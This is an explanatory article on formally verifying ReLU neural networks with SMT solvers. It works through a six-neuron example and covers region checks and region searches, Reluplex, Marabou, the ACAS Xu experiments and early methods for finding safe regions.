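# Finding input regions where a neural network's output provably stays above a threshold, using SMT solvers

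## When a region of inputs counts as safe, and the two questions a solver can be asked

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish properties of programs and machines. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input within stated limits, usually infinitely many. One simple property to prove is that a network's single numerical output never falls below a chosen threshold. This matters when the output is a score that should be high, such as the predicted quality of the signal that a circuit sends. An engineer may have a range of circuit settings and want a proof that the score stays high across all of it, or may want the computer to find such a range, which is much harder.

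### The network, the threshold and the safe set

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each node in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds a constant and passes the resulting sum z through an activation function. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, use the rectified linear unit, R(z) = max(0, z). This function leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. The weights are set by training and stay constant afterward, so the trained network is a fixed function f. This function is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces, which meet where some hidden neuron's sum z crosses 0.

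A network with one input x, between 0 and 10, and six hidden neurons is large enough to show most of the difficulties:

f(x) = 3R(x − 1) − 6R(x − 2) + 3R(x − 3) + R(x − 4) − R(x − 6) − R(x − 8)

Below x = 1, every neuron outputs 0, and so does the network. At x = 1 a neuron switches on and f rises with slope 3. The neuron that switches on at 2 has weight −6, which changes the slope to −3, and the one that switches on at 3 returns the slope to 0. From x = 4, the remaining terms add a lower, wider hill, where f rises with slope 1 until 6, stays level until 8, and falls with slope −1 until 10.

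| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let T = 1 be the threshold that the output must reach or exceed. The output f(x) does so only on [4/3, 8/3], around the narrow peak, and on [5, 9], around the wide hill. A safe region is any set of inputs on which f is at least T at every point. For example, [6, 7.5] is safe, but [2, 3] is not, because f(3) = 0.

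### Checking a region that somebody has already chosen

Networks of practical size have far too many straight pieces for anyone to work this out by hand. The usual exact tool is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. The formula may contain statements from a background theory such as arithmetic. *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (2026) lists three possible answers: "sat", with values that satisfy the formula; "unsat", when no such values exist; and "unknown", typically after a timeout or numerical trouble.

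For ReLU networks the right theory is linear real arithmetic, whose statements compare sums of variables multiplied by rational constants. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, spells out the translation. A neuron with sum z and output h becomes

(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z)

and the formula for the whole network joins all of these with "and", along with one equation for each weighted sum. The translation takes polynomial time and involves no approximation: the formula is true of an input and an output exactly when the network computes that output from that input.

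Now take a region B, say an interval, or a box if there are several inputs. The region check is the question whether this statement is true:

for all x: if x is in B, then f(x) ≥ T

A solver looks for values that make a formula true, whereas the statement is about all values. Negation bridges the gap. The statement fails exactly when some x lies in B and has an output below T. It therefore holds exactly when the formula

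x is in B and f(x) < T

is unsatisfiable. Encoding the negation of the desired property is the convention across the field, as *MUC-G4* (2025) notes, and it has a consequence that confuses newcomers: "unsat" is the good answer. It amounts to a proof that B is safe. The answer "sat" comes with a counterexample, a point of B where the output is too low.

With B = [5, 9] and T = 1, the query for the example consists of 5 ≤ x ≤ 9, the six two-case formulas, the equation for the output y, and y < 1. The neurons that switch on at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are on throughout this interval, so only the ones at 6 and 8 need to be considered. If x is at most 6, the output is x − 4, which is below 1 only when x is below 5. Between 6 and 8 the output is 2. Above 8 it is 10 − x, which is below 1 only when x exceeds 9. Every case contradicts the query, so the answer is "unsat" and the region is safe. For B = [1, 3]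 the solver would answer "sat" and might return x = 1, where the output is 0. This is easy with six neurons, but researchers spent most of the 2010s working on how to get through the cases of a network with hundreds.

### Searching for a region

The second problem leaves the location of the region open and fixes only its shape. In the simplest version the region consists of all points within a distance r of some centre c, and the region search is the question whether the following is true, and for which c:

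there is a c such that for all x: if |x − c| ≤ r, then f(x) ≥ T

The number r is the stability radius. When r = 0, the region is a single point, and the task is to find one input with f(x) ≥ T, which a solver can do in a single call. An optimiser maximising f would return x = 2, where f(x) = 3.

With r = 1, that answer doesn't work. The interval around 2 runs from 1 to 3, and the output is 0 at both ends. No other centre on the peak works either, because the safe interval there is only 4/3 wide and the region needs a width of 2. The only usable centres are those from 6 to 8, whose regions fit inside the safe interval [5, 9]. They lie on a plateau a third lower than the peak.

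In *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks*, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) worked with analog circuits at Intel, where the value applied to a pin differs slightly from the value the system samples. A setting therefore has to be good everywhere within some radius of the chosen value, not just at that exact value. For most settings they required a radius of 10% of the setting's value, since the sampling error can grow with it. For a setting that counts clock ticks, they used a fixed radius of 5 ticks. For several settings together, they measured distance by the largest difference in any single one (the Chebyshev norm), which makes the region a box and keeps the formula linear.

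### Knobs and free inputs

In the example the engineer chooses x, but most real systems also have inputs that nobody can choose. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024), a paper on the software tool that grew out of the 2020 work, calls the designer's variables knobs. On a circuit board these include the layout, component spacing, wire thickness and the properties of the insulating layers. Designers fix them before the board goes into service. The other inputs, called free inputs, take their values from the environment while the system runs.

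Suppose a network predicts the signal quality of a transmitter on a scale from 0 to 1 and the designer wants at least 0.9. Wire thickness is a knob. If the network also takes the operating temperature, that is a free input, and a good design has to work at every temperature in the permitted range. Write p for the knob settings that the designer chooses, q for the settings that the device really ends up with, and x from now on for the free inputs alone. The search becomes:

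there is a p such that for all q within r of p, and for all permitted x: f(q, x) ≥ T

The order of the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" matters in engineering. Suppose a thick wire works only in the heat and a thin one works only in the cold. For every temperature there is a wire that works, but neither wire works at every temperature, and the designer has to pick one before knowing the weather.

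If there are no knobs, the search becomes a region check. When every variable is a knob, as in the six-neuron example, the search still needs "for all", because every setting within the radius of the chosen one must work too. Stability differs from the better-known idea of robustness, which usually concerns small changes to one given input, such as a photograph that a classifier should keep labelling correctly. Because the centre is given, testing robustness at a given radius is a region check.

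### Why "there is" followed by "for all" is harder

Negation reduced the check to a single solver call, but it does not help with the search. The negation of "there is a c such that for all x" is "for all c there is an x", which still contains both kinds of quantifier. Solving for c and x together, with the constraints |x − c| ≤ r and f(x) ≥ T, does not work either, because the solver could return c = 2 and x = 2. This shows that f(2) ≥ T but leaves the other points within r of 2 unchecked.

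Many verification tools exclude such formulas. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a language for writing specifications of networks, with a compiler that passes them to Marabou, a dedicated verifier for neural networks. Marabou accepts only "there is" queries, so a specification that alternates quantifiers produces an error.

The obstacle is cost, since the question always has an answer that a computer could in principle find. Bollig proves that a computer can decide any sentence of linear real arithmetic, however its quantifiers alternate, and any such sentence about ReLU networks as well. A classical route is quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula into an equivalent one with no quantifiers. In the example, eliminating x from "for all x: if |x − c| ≤ r, then f(x) ≥ 1" leaves

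(c − r ≥ 4/3 and c + r ≤ 8/3) or (c − r ≥ 5 and c + r ≤ 9)

and picking a c is then trivial. But the elimination has in effect mapped the entire safe set just to find one place in it. *Quantified Linear and Polynomial Arithmetic Satisfiability via Template-based Skolemization* (2024) recalls the classical result that the running time of elimination is doubly exponential even for linear formulas.

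Complexity theory describes the gap between the two questions more precisely. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, but a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. A proposed centre for a safe region has no such quick test, because confirming it requires a whole region check. *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) generalises this difference. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of problem classes starting with NP, and most computer scientists believe that each level is strictly harder than the one below. Sentences about real numbers with addition and order move up one level with each alternation of quantifiers, and a region search has one alternation. The theorem describes the hardest sentences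 of that form, so some searches can still be easy, including the one-input example.

Solvers can try to exploit that room by instantiation, which means replacing the variable after "for all" with a few particular terms. In the example with r = 1, the conditions f(c − 1) ≥ 1 and f(c + 1) ≥ 1 are enough, because they leave only the centres from 6 to 8. Other functions might dip below the threshold between the two ends, and then the solver needs more instances. *An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (2015) developed this into procedures for formulas with one quantifier alternation, and its implementation in the solver CVC4 beat the existing tools on benchmarks from program analysis and synthesis.

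Neural networks were harder to solve. When Brauße and colleagues gave the quantified formulas for their Intel problems directly to CVC4 and to Z3, another leading SMT solver, neither solved any of them. They used the 2020 versions, so the result may not hold for later ones. Because of this failure, they instead proposed one centre at a time and checked it. A naive version of this search might never end, since a failed check at c = 2 rules out only that centre and leaves infinitely many to try. Their algorithm, GearSAT, rules out many more centres with each failed check.

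### What a proof covers

A proof of safety applies to the formula the solver received, which can fail to match the working device for several reasons. A mundane one is an error in converting units. *Vehicle* gives the example of a car controller whose sensor readings may lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. The network takes inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the limits in the solver's query are 0.09375 and 0.90625. If the scaling were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but for the wrong region. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines what a query means by giving a formal semantics to the format that verifiers share. Its developers announced benchmarks in the new version for VNN-COMP 2026, the field's competition.

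Another gap arises because the formula treats weights and inputs as real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded ones, at a precision of 4 to 32 bits. *Vehicle* calls handling this mismatch an open problem. Most dedicated verifiers also round, and their errors can accumulate, as Brauße and colleagues point out in the SMLP paper. SMT solvers with exact arithmetic avoid rounding errors of their own but run more slowly, and they still prove a statement about the network in real numbers.

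The largest gap is between the network and the circuit it models, because a region can be safe for the network but unsafe for the hardware. Engineers train the network on measurements because they have no formula for the circuit, and those measurements may be sparse or even inconsistent. The 2020 team tested this gap by drawing 100 random settings from each region that had passed and asking Intel's laboratory to measure the real output. For one receiver dataset, 790 of 1,600 regions still met the threshold, as did 1,106 of 1,463 for the matching transmitter dataset.

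## Checking one given region, 2010 to 2019

Researchers first tried general-purpose SMT solvers on the region check, but these could handle only tiny networks. Within a decade, solvers built for neural networks could handle hundreds of neurons, mostly by avoiding unnecessary case distinctions.

### General-purpose solvers

The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the field back to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Their networks used the sigmoid activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve that linear arithmetic cannot express, so they replaced each network with a coarser, piecewise linear one. They built it so that if the coarse network was safe, the real one had to be safe too. They checked the coarse network with HySAT, an existing solver. If HySAT found a counterexample, they ran the real network on the same input. If the real output was safe,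 the counterexample came from the approximation, so they made the approximation finer and tried again.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* tested its method on a network that predicts the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples, which the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) calls tiny by the standards of its day. The post also questions whether the property is worth proving, since an engineer who needs an output to stay within a range can clip it. This objection is fair for a steering angle, but it fails when the network predicts the quality of a circuit, because clipping the predicted score doesn't change the circuit.

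In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied iSAT3, HySAT's successor, to a network that has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart (*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*). The network chooses a new force on the cart every 20 milliseconds. A proof covering several steps needs a formula that contains a copy of the network and the laws of motion for each step.

The solver works by narrowing intervals. For example, suppose h = x + y, where h is between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3, and y between 4 and 10. Then h must be at least 5 and y at most 8. When the solver can narrow no further, it splits an interval in two and continues with each part.

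With a plain translation of the system into formulas, the solver took 2 seconds to check a simple property for one step, 95 for two and 660 for three. Four steps exceeded the 15-minute limit, so the solver could cover only 60 milliseconds of balancing. The translation had broken the calculation into hundreds of small constraints, and the solver kept returning to the same ones because it processed them in a bad order. Scheibler and colleagues then added routines that calculate the bounds for the whole network, or for a whole step of the motion, at once. Three steps now took 0.4 seconds, and 500 steps took 75 seconds. For a harder property, which required reasoning backward from outputs to inputs, the solver could now cover at least ten steps instead of two. Scheibler and colleagues still considered only very basic safety properties to be within reach.

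### One choice per neuron

Unlike sigmoid networks, ReLU networks need no approximation, but the "or" in each neuron's two-case formula makes them hard to check. A typical SMT solver has a search engine that chooses one side of each "or" and an arithmetic solver that tests whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold at once. Each test takes only polynomial time, because linear constraints joined by "and" form a linear program. But a network with n hidden neurons has up to 2^n combinations of choices, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

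Katz and colleagues report that solvers come close to this worst case in practice. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) write in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* that early work with general solvers was limited to networks of roughly tens of neurons.

Mixed-integer programming, a standard technique in industrial planning, expresses the same choice in a different way. It gives each neuron a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 and a constant M larger than any value the neuron's sum z can take, positive or negative. The neuron with sum z and output h becomes

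h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − b), h ≤ Mb

When b = 1, these constraints force h = z, and when b = 0, they force h = 0. The constraints no longer contain an "or", but the program still has to choose b for every neuron. When the region is a box, a suitable M always exists because the inputs are bounded. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this isn't guaranteed when the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

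### Why the check is NP-complete

A better encoding is unlikely to avoid exponential running time in every case. Katz and colleagues showed that a fast method for the region check could also be used to quickly solve 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

The proof turns the clauses into a network. Each variable becomes an input, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with three terms a, b and c becomes

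1 − R(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values for all n clauses. Some input makes the output reach n exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

There is a catch, because the inputs are real numbers. If every input is 0.5, every clause has the value 1, so even a contradictory list of clauses would seem satisfiable. The remedy is to calculate one more quantity for each input x,

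R(ε − x) + R(x − 1 + ε)

where ε is a small positive number. Between 0 and 1, this quantity equals ε only at the two ends, so requiring it to equal ε leaves only 0 and 1 as possible inputs. The 2017 proof required it only to lie between 0 and ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition, including 0.5, so the proof as printed did not work.

Sälzer and Lange repaired this step and another one. To show that the problem belongs to NP, the 2017 paper proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. It did not show that a counterexample of manageable length exists, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on. This leaves a linear program, and any linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one of manageable length, so the theorem still holds.

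Their version of the proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below some constant, the check takes polynomial time, however many inputs there are. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so depth isn't needed to make it hard. The six-neuron example also has one hidden layer and one output, but it is easy because it has only one input. Its neurons switch at six points, which divide the line into seven pieces, so only seven of the 2^6 = 64 on/off combinations can occur.

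### Neurons that never switch inside the region

A region check covers only the inputs in one region, where many neurons may be always on or always off. The verifier doesn't have to choose between on and off for these fixed neurons. To find them, it can calculate the range of each neuron's sum with interval arithmetic, which adds the smallest possible values of all the terms to get the lower bound and the largest to get the upper bound. Here are the ranges for the example on the region [6, 8].

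| Term of f(x) | Range of the neuron's sum z | State | Range of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3R(x − 1) | 5 to 7 | on | 15 to 21 |
| −6R(x − 2) | 4 to 6 | on | −36 to −24 |
| 3R(x − 3) | 3 to 5 | on | 9 to 15 |
| R(x − 4) | 2 to 4 | on | 2 to 4 |
| −R(x − 6) | 0 to 2 | on | −2 to 0 |
| −R(x − 8) | −2 to 0 | off | 0 |

Every neuron is fixed, so f is a single linear function on this region. Replacing each active R(z) with z and leaving out the last term gives

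f(x) = 3(x − 1) − 6(x − 2) + 3(x − 3) + (x − 4) − (x − 6) = 2

The region is safe for T = 1, and the proof needed no cases at all.

Interval arithmetic alone would not have proved this, because adding up the last column only shows that the output is between −12 and 16. The lower bound of −12 adds the smallest value of the first term, at x = 6, to the smallest value of the second, at x = 8, and no single x produces both.

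One solution is to cut the region into pieces. On a piece of width w inside [6, 8], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 − 7w, so 14 pieces of width 1/7 are enough to prove that the output is at least 1. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 14 parts makes 14^5 = 537,824 pieces.

On [5, 7], the neuron that switches on at 6 is not fixed, because its sum runs from −1 to 1. The other five are fixed, so there are two cases instead of 64:

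- If x is at most 6, the neuron is off and f(x) = x − 4. The smallest value is 1, at x = 5.
- If x is at least 6, the neuron is on and f(x) = 2.

The minimum over the whole region is 1, which just meets the threshold. Interval arithmetic would never prove this, however small the pieces the region is cut into, because it gives a piece of width w that starts at x = 5 a lower bound of 1 − 6w, which is always below 1. Splitting on the neuron gives the exact answer because each case is a linear program.

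### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Before 2017, some researchers considered only regions so small that every neuron stayed either on or off throughout, so there were no choices to make. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced that year, also works on larger regions. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard method for testing whether a set of linear constraints can all be satisfied at once.

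Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. Some variables are independent, and equations determine the others. An *update* changes an independent variable and recalculates the ones that depend on it. If a dependent variable is outside its permitted range, simplex performs a *pivot*, which rewrites an equation so that the dependent variable swaps roles with an independent one. Simplex can then update that variable directly. If no independent variable in the equation can move in the needed direction, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is "unsat".

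Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, the weighted sum z and the output h. The equations that define the weighted sums are linear, but the constraint h = max(0, z) is not, so Reluplex lets the variables violate it temporarily. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints and then looks for pairs that violate the ReLU constraint. To repair a pair, it changes either h or z. This may push other variables out of their ranges, and simplex then has to correct them.

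The paper illustrates this with a small network whose output is y = R(x) + R(−x). The solver searches for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The neurons' input sums are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, their outputs are h₁ and h₂, and every variable starts at 0.

1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, one of these has to rise. Reluplex sets h₁ to 0.5.
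3. All the linear constraints now hold, but z₁ is 0 and h₁ is 0.5, so the first pair is broken. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ = x, the input becomes 0.5 as well, and z₂ becomes −0.5.
5. The second pair is fine, because R(−0.5) = 0 = h₂. The answer is "sat", with x = 0.5.

Reluplex found this answer without ever asking whether a neuron was on or off. A general SMT solver would have started by choosing.

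Repairs alone can't always settle the question, as the region [5, 7] in the six-neuron example shows. Substituting the five fixed neurons leaves two equations for the neuron that switches on at 6: z = x − 6 and y = x − 4 − h. The basic version of simplex handles only "at most" and "at least" inequalities, so the query here is for an output of at most 0.9.

At x = 5 and h = 0, the output is 1, which is too high. Simplex can lower it by raising h to 0.1, but z is −1, so h should be 0. If Reluplex resets h to 0, the output returns to 1. If it raises z to 0.1 instead, x moves to 6.1 and the output becomes 2. Since no counterexample exists, these repairs could go on forever.

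To guarantee that it terminates, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair. In the experiments, once the count reached 5, a number that had worked well in trials, it split on the neuron and considered the two cases separately. In the example, these are the same two cases as before. Both give outputs of at least 1, so the answer is "unsat".

A verifier can often avoid this split by tightening bounds. Rewriting the second equation gives h = x − 4 − y. Since x is at least 5 and y may be at most 0.9, h must be at least 0.1. A neuron with a positive output is on, so any counterexample would have to lie in the second case, where the output is always 2. This reasoning works backward from the required output, so it is stronger than calculating ranges from the inputs alone. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

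Reluplex can also use conflicting bounds to identify which earlier splits caused the conflict. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and then derives a lower bound for some variable that exceeds its upper bound. If the conflict follows from the fifth split, Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth immediately instead of trying their other cases.

Reluplex is a complete verifier: given enough time and exact arithmetic, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. But like most dedicated verifiers, the implementation rounded its numbers, since exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower and a large network can need millions of pivots. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and, if the error exceeded one millionth, recalculated its equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed at most two recalculations, but according to the paper,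 the implementation still does not guarantee correct answers. A wrong answer is most likely where the output only just reaches the threshold, as it does at x = 5 in the example.

### The aircraft experiments

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft then under development. Its rules filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers had tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

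Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight easy, satisfiable queries about whether an output could reach some value. With four hours for each query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Solving these queries only required finding a single input, so the results don't measure how fast each tool proves that an entire region is safe.

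The main experiments did include such proofs. One property is a region check like the one described earlier, with the inequality reversed. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must never exceed 1,500. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours, or nearly three hours each. They needed about 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network, which is far fewer than 2^300.

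Reluplex checked smaller regions much faster. In another property, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching, and the network must not report "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 minutes each. It did not finish checking that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, a property that covered almost the full range of all five inputs.

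A failed proof could be useful too. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input where one network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The most informative experiment for finding a safe region around a chosen point tested robustness. The team chose five points and checked whether the network's advice stayed the same when every input could move by up to a given distance. The results for three of the points are below, with times in seconds.

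| Permitted change | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 | proof, 863 | proof, 14,560 |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 | proof, 436 | proof, 4,344 |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 | proof, 99 | proof, 1,331 |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 | proof, 53 | proof, 221 |
| 0.01 | proof, 57 | proof, 1 | proof, 6 |

At point 5, a radius ten times as large made the proof more than 2,000 times slower. A larger box leaves more neurons unfixed, and each of them may need a split. Proof times also vary widely between points, so the radius alone does not predict them. Repeating the check at one centre with different radii narrows down the largest radius that works. For point 1, it is between 0.025 and 0.05.

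### Marabou and splitting the work

Reluplex was a prototype, and many of the same researchers replaced it in 2019 with Marabou. Reluplex relied on an external simplex solver, and passing queries back and forth slowed it down. Marabou has its own simplex solver and also accepts piecewise linear functions other than ReLU, such as the maximum of several values.

Marabou also uses the structure of the whole network to tighten bounds. It expresses each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs, rather than storing only a smallest and largest number. This addresses the weakness that produced −12 in the example. On [6, 8], the formulas for the five active neurons all contain x, which cancels out when Marabou adds them up, leaving exactly 2.

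The tool ReluVal already worked with such formulas. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, it was generally faster than Marabou with four processor cores. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average and finished every query within two hours.

Marabou divides a query into parts that different cores can solve independently. Wu and colleagues developed this approach further in 2020 under the name Split-and-Conquer. Split-and-Conquer first divides the query into several parts and gives each a short time limit. If it finds a counterexample in any part, it stops and returns "sat". If it proves a part safe, it discards it. When a part runs out of time, it divides that part again and gives the new parts a longer limit. It returns "unsat" once no parts are left.

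An attempt that runs out of time is wasted, but the proportion of such attempts is limited. If each one creates N new parts, and the first division also makes at least N parts, then fewer than one in N attempts on an "unsat" query can time out. With N = 4, that is fewer than a quarter.

The program can divide a query by cutting the range of an input. For example, two neurons are unfixed on [5, 9], the ones that switch on at 6 and 8. Cutting at 7 leaves only one unfixed in each half. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. An image network may have thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel fixes hardly any neurons.

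For such networks, it is better to split directly on a neuron, so that it is on in one part and off in the other. Some neurons are much better to split on than others. Suppose splitting on one neuron creates parts that take 10 and 300 seconds to check, and splitting on another creates parts that take 150 and 160. Both pairs take 310 seconds in total, but two processors working in parallel finish the first pair in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

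To predict which splits will be balanced, Wu and colleagues use a measure they call polarity. If a neuron's sum can range from a, which is negative, to b, which is positive, its polarity is

(a + b)/(b − a)

A value near 0 means the range extends about equally far on both sides of zero. On [5, 7], the neuron that switches on at 6 has a sum between −1 and 1 and a polarity of 0. On [5, 9], its sum runs from −1 to 3 and its polarity is 0.5. When polarity is close to 1, the "off" part is probably easy, but the "on" part is nearly as hard as the original query. Polarity is only an estimate, and the team found that many splits make no progress because one or even both of the new parts can take as long as the whole query did.

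In their tests, the improved Marabou beat its earlier version and competitors such as Neurify, especially on networks with many inputs. Wu and colleagues estimated that the specialised tools could handle networks of hundreds to a few thousand neurons, which was still several orders of magnitude smaller than many networks in real use. Later tools can handle much larger networks.

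## First searches for safe regions, 2016 to 2019

A verifier such as Reluplex can try to prove that a region is safe, but someone has to supply the region. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers began to automate this step with programs that proposed regions for the verifier to check. The programs based these regions on a given input, clusters of labelled data or the on/off pattern of the neurons.

### From labels to a threshold

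Most of this work concerns classifiers, networks that give a score to each of several labels and choose the label with the highest score. The property to prove is that the label stays the same throughout a region. This is the threshold question in another form. If l is the label at the centre of the region and l′ is a different label, let

g(x) = (score of l at x) − (score of l′ at x)

The network gives l a higher score than l′ exactly when the difference g(x) is above 0. Both scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so g is too, and a verifier can treat it as the single output of a ReLU network. With ten labels there are nine such differences, and the label stays the same only where all nine are above 0. In the ACAS Xu networks, the output is the label with the lowest score, so the subtraction is reversed.

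The literature calls a counterexample to this property an adversarial example, especially when it looks almost identical to the original input.

### The largest safe ball around one input

If a ball around a point is safe, every smaller ball around that point is safe too. Each point therefore has a largest safe radius, the distance to the nearest counterexample. Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, named this distance pointwise robustness and wrote an exact formula for it, using the same two cases for each neuron as the SMT encoding.

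Solving the exact formula was too slow, so the search was limited to inputs that leave every neuron in the same state as at the given point. These inputs lie in one linear piece of the network, where finding the nearest counterexample is a linear program. The search also covered only counterexamples that receive the label with the second-highest score at the given point.

The result can be too large, because a nearer counterexample may lie on another piece, so the method cannot prove that any ball is safe. In the six-neuron example with T = 1, the method finds the correct radius, 0.5, from x = 5.5, because the piece there runs from 4 to 6 and the output falls below 1 to the left of 5. It fails from x = 6.5, where the piece runs from 6 to 8 and the output is 2 throughout. The linear program finds no counterexample on that piece, although the largest safe radius is only 1.5.

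The linear program was still better at finding counterexamples than an earlier optimisation method. Bastani and colleagues tested both on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They counted the test images for which each method found a counterexample that changed no pixel by more than 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The earlier method found one for 1.32% of the images, and the linear program for 7.15%. Retraining the network on the earlier method's counterexamples lowered that method's count to 0.99%, but the linear program still found counterexamples for 6.97%. Retraining had mostly made the network resistant to the earlier method's search, which is a good reason to want a proof that no counterexamples exist.

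Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, obtained such proofs by running Reluplex inside a binary search. The search keeps a lower bound, the largest radius proved safe so far, and an upper bound, the distance to the nearest known counterexample. Starting from x = 6.5 in the six-neuron example, with x = 4 as a known counterexample, the bounds are 0 and 2.5. The search could then go as follows:

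1. It checks the midpoint, 1.25. The region from 5.25 to 7.75 is safe, so the lower bound rises to 1.25.
2. It checks 1.875. The solver returns a counterexample, say x = 4.8, where the output is 0.8. The upper bound falls to the distance of that point, 1.7.
3. It checks 1.475. The region from 5.025 to 7.975 is safe, so the lower bound rises to 1.475.

Each check at least halves the gap, so 12 checks are enough to bring it below 0.001, the precision Carlini and colleagues used. To save checks, they took the first counterexample from a fast attack that follows the network's gradient.

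Their network read MNIST digits and had three layers of 24 neurons. They also tested a version hardened by adversarial training, which adds counterexamples to the training data. For each of ten images they ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels. They measured distance either by the largest change in any pixel or by the sum of all the changes. The sum needs absolute values, which they built from ReLUs:

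|x| = R(2x) − x

This adds 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that has only 72. Many searches timed out, as the table shows. Its last column gives the average distance to the nearest counterexample in the searches that finished, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

| Network | Distance | Finished | Timed out | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | largest change | 38 | 52 | 0.038 |
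| Ordinary | sum of changes | 6 | 84 | 1.731 |
| Hardened | largest change | 81 | 9 | 0.193 |
| Hardened | sum of changes | 64 | 26 | 6.36 |

A ball is safe only if none of the nine wrong labels appears in it. Six searches finished in the second row, so no image had a finished search for all nine labels.

Hardening increased the average distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165 across the 35 searches that finished for both networks under the first measure. In seven of those searches, the distance decreased. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the hardened network was so much easier to verify. They suspected that fewer of its neurons switched between an image and its counterexample, but they found no significant difference.

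The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that relying on an SMT solver makes this search too slow for large networks, and cites newer, more efficient methods. In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis used a geometric method that fits a ball into the network's linear pieces. Their algorithm gives a provably safe radius almost immediately, then raises it until it is exact.

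### DeepSafe: regions from clusters of data

Checking a ball around one input gives little information about the rest of the input space. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses known inputs to choose which regions to check. It looks for places where many inputs with the same label lie close together, because the network should probably give that label to every input among them.

DeepSafe finds such groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres until nothing changes. DeepSafe starts with as many clusters as there are labels, then runs k-means again inside any cluster that contains several labels, until every cluster has a single label.

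Each cluster then becomes a candidate region centred on the mean of its points. The radius is the points' average distance from the centre, not the largest, because the edge of a cluster often lies where data are sparse. The 2017 version shrinks regions only in this way, before the check. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, DeepSafe reports it and does not try a smaller radius.

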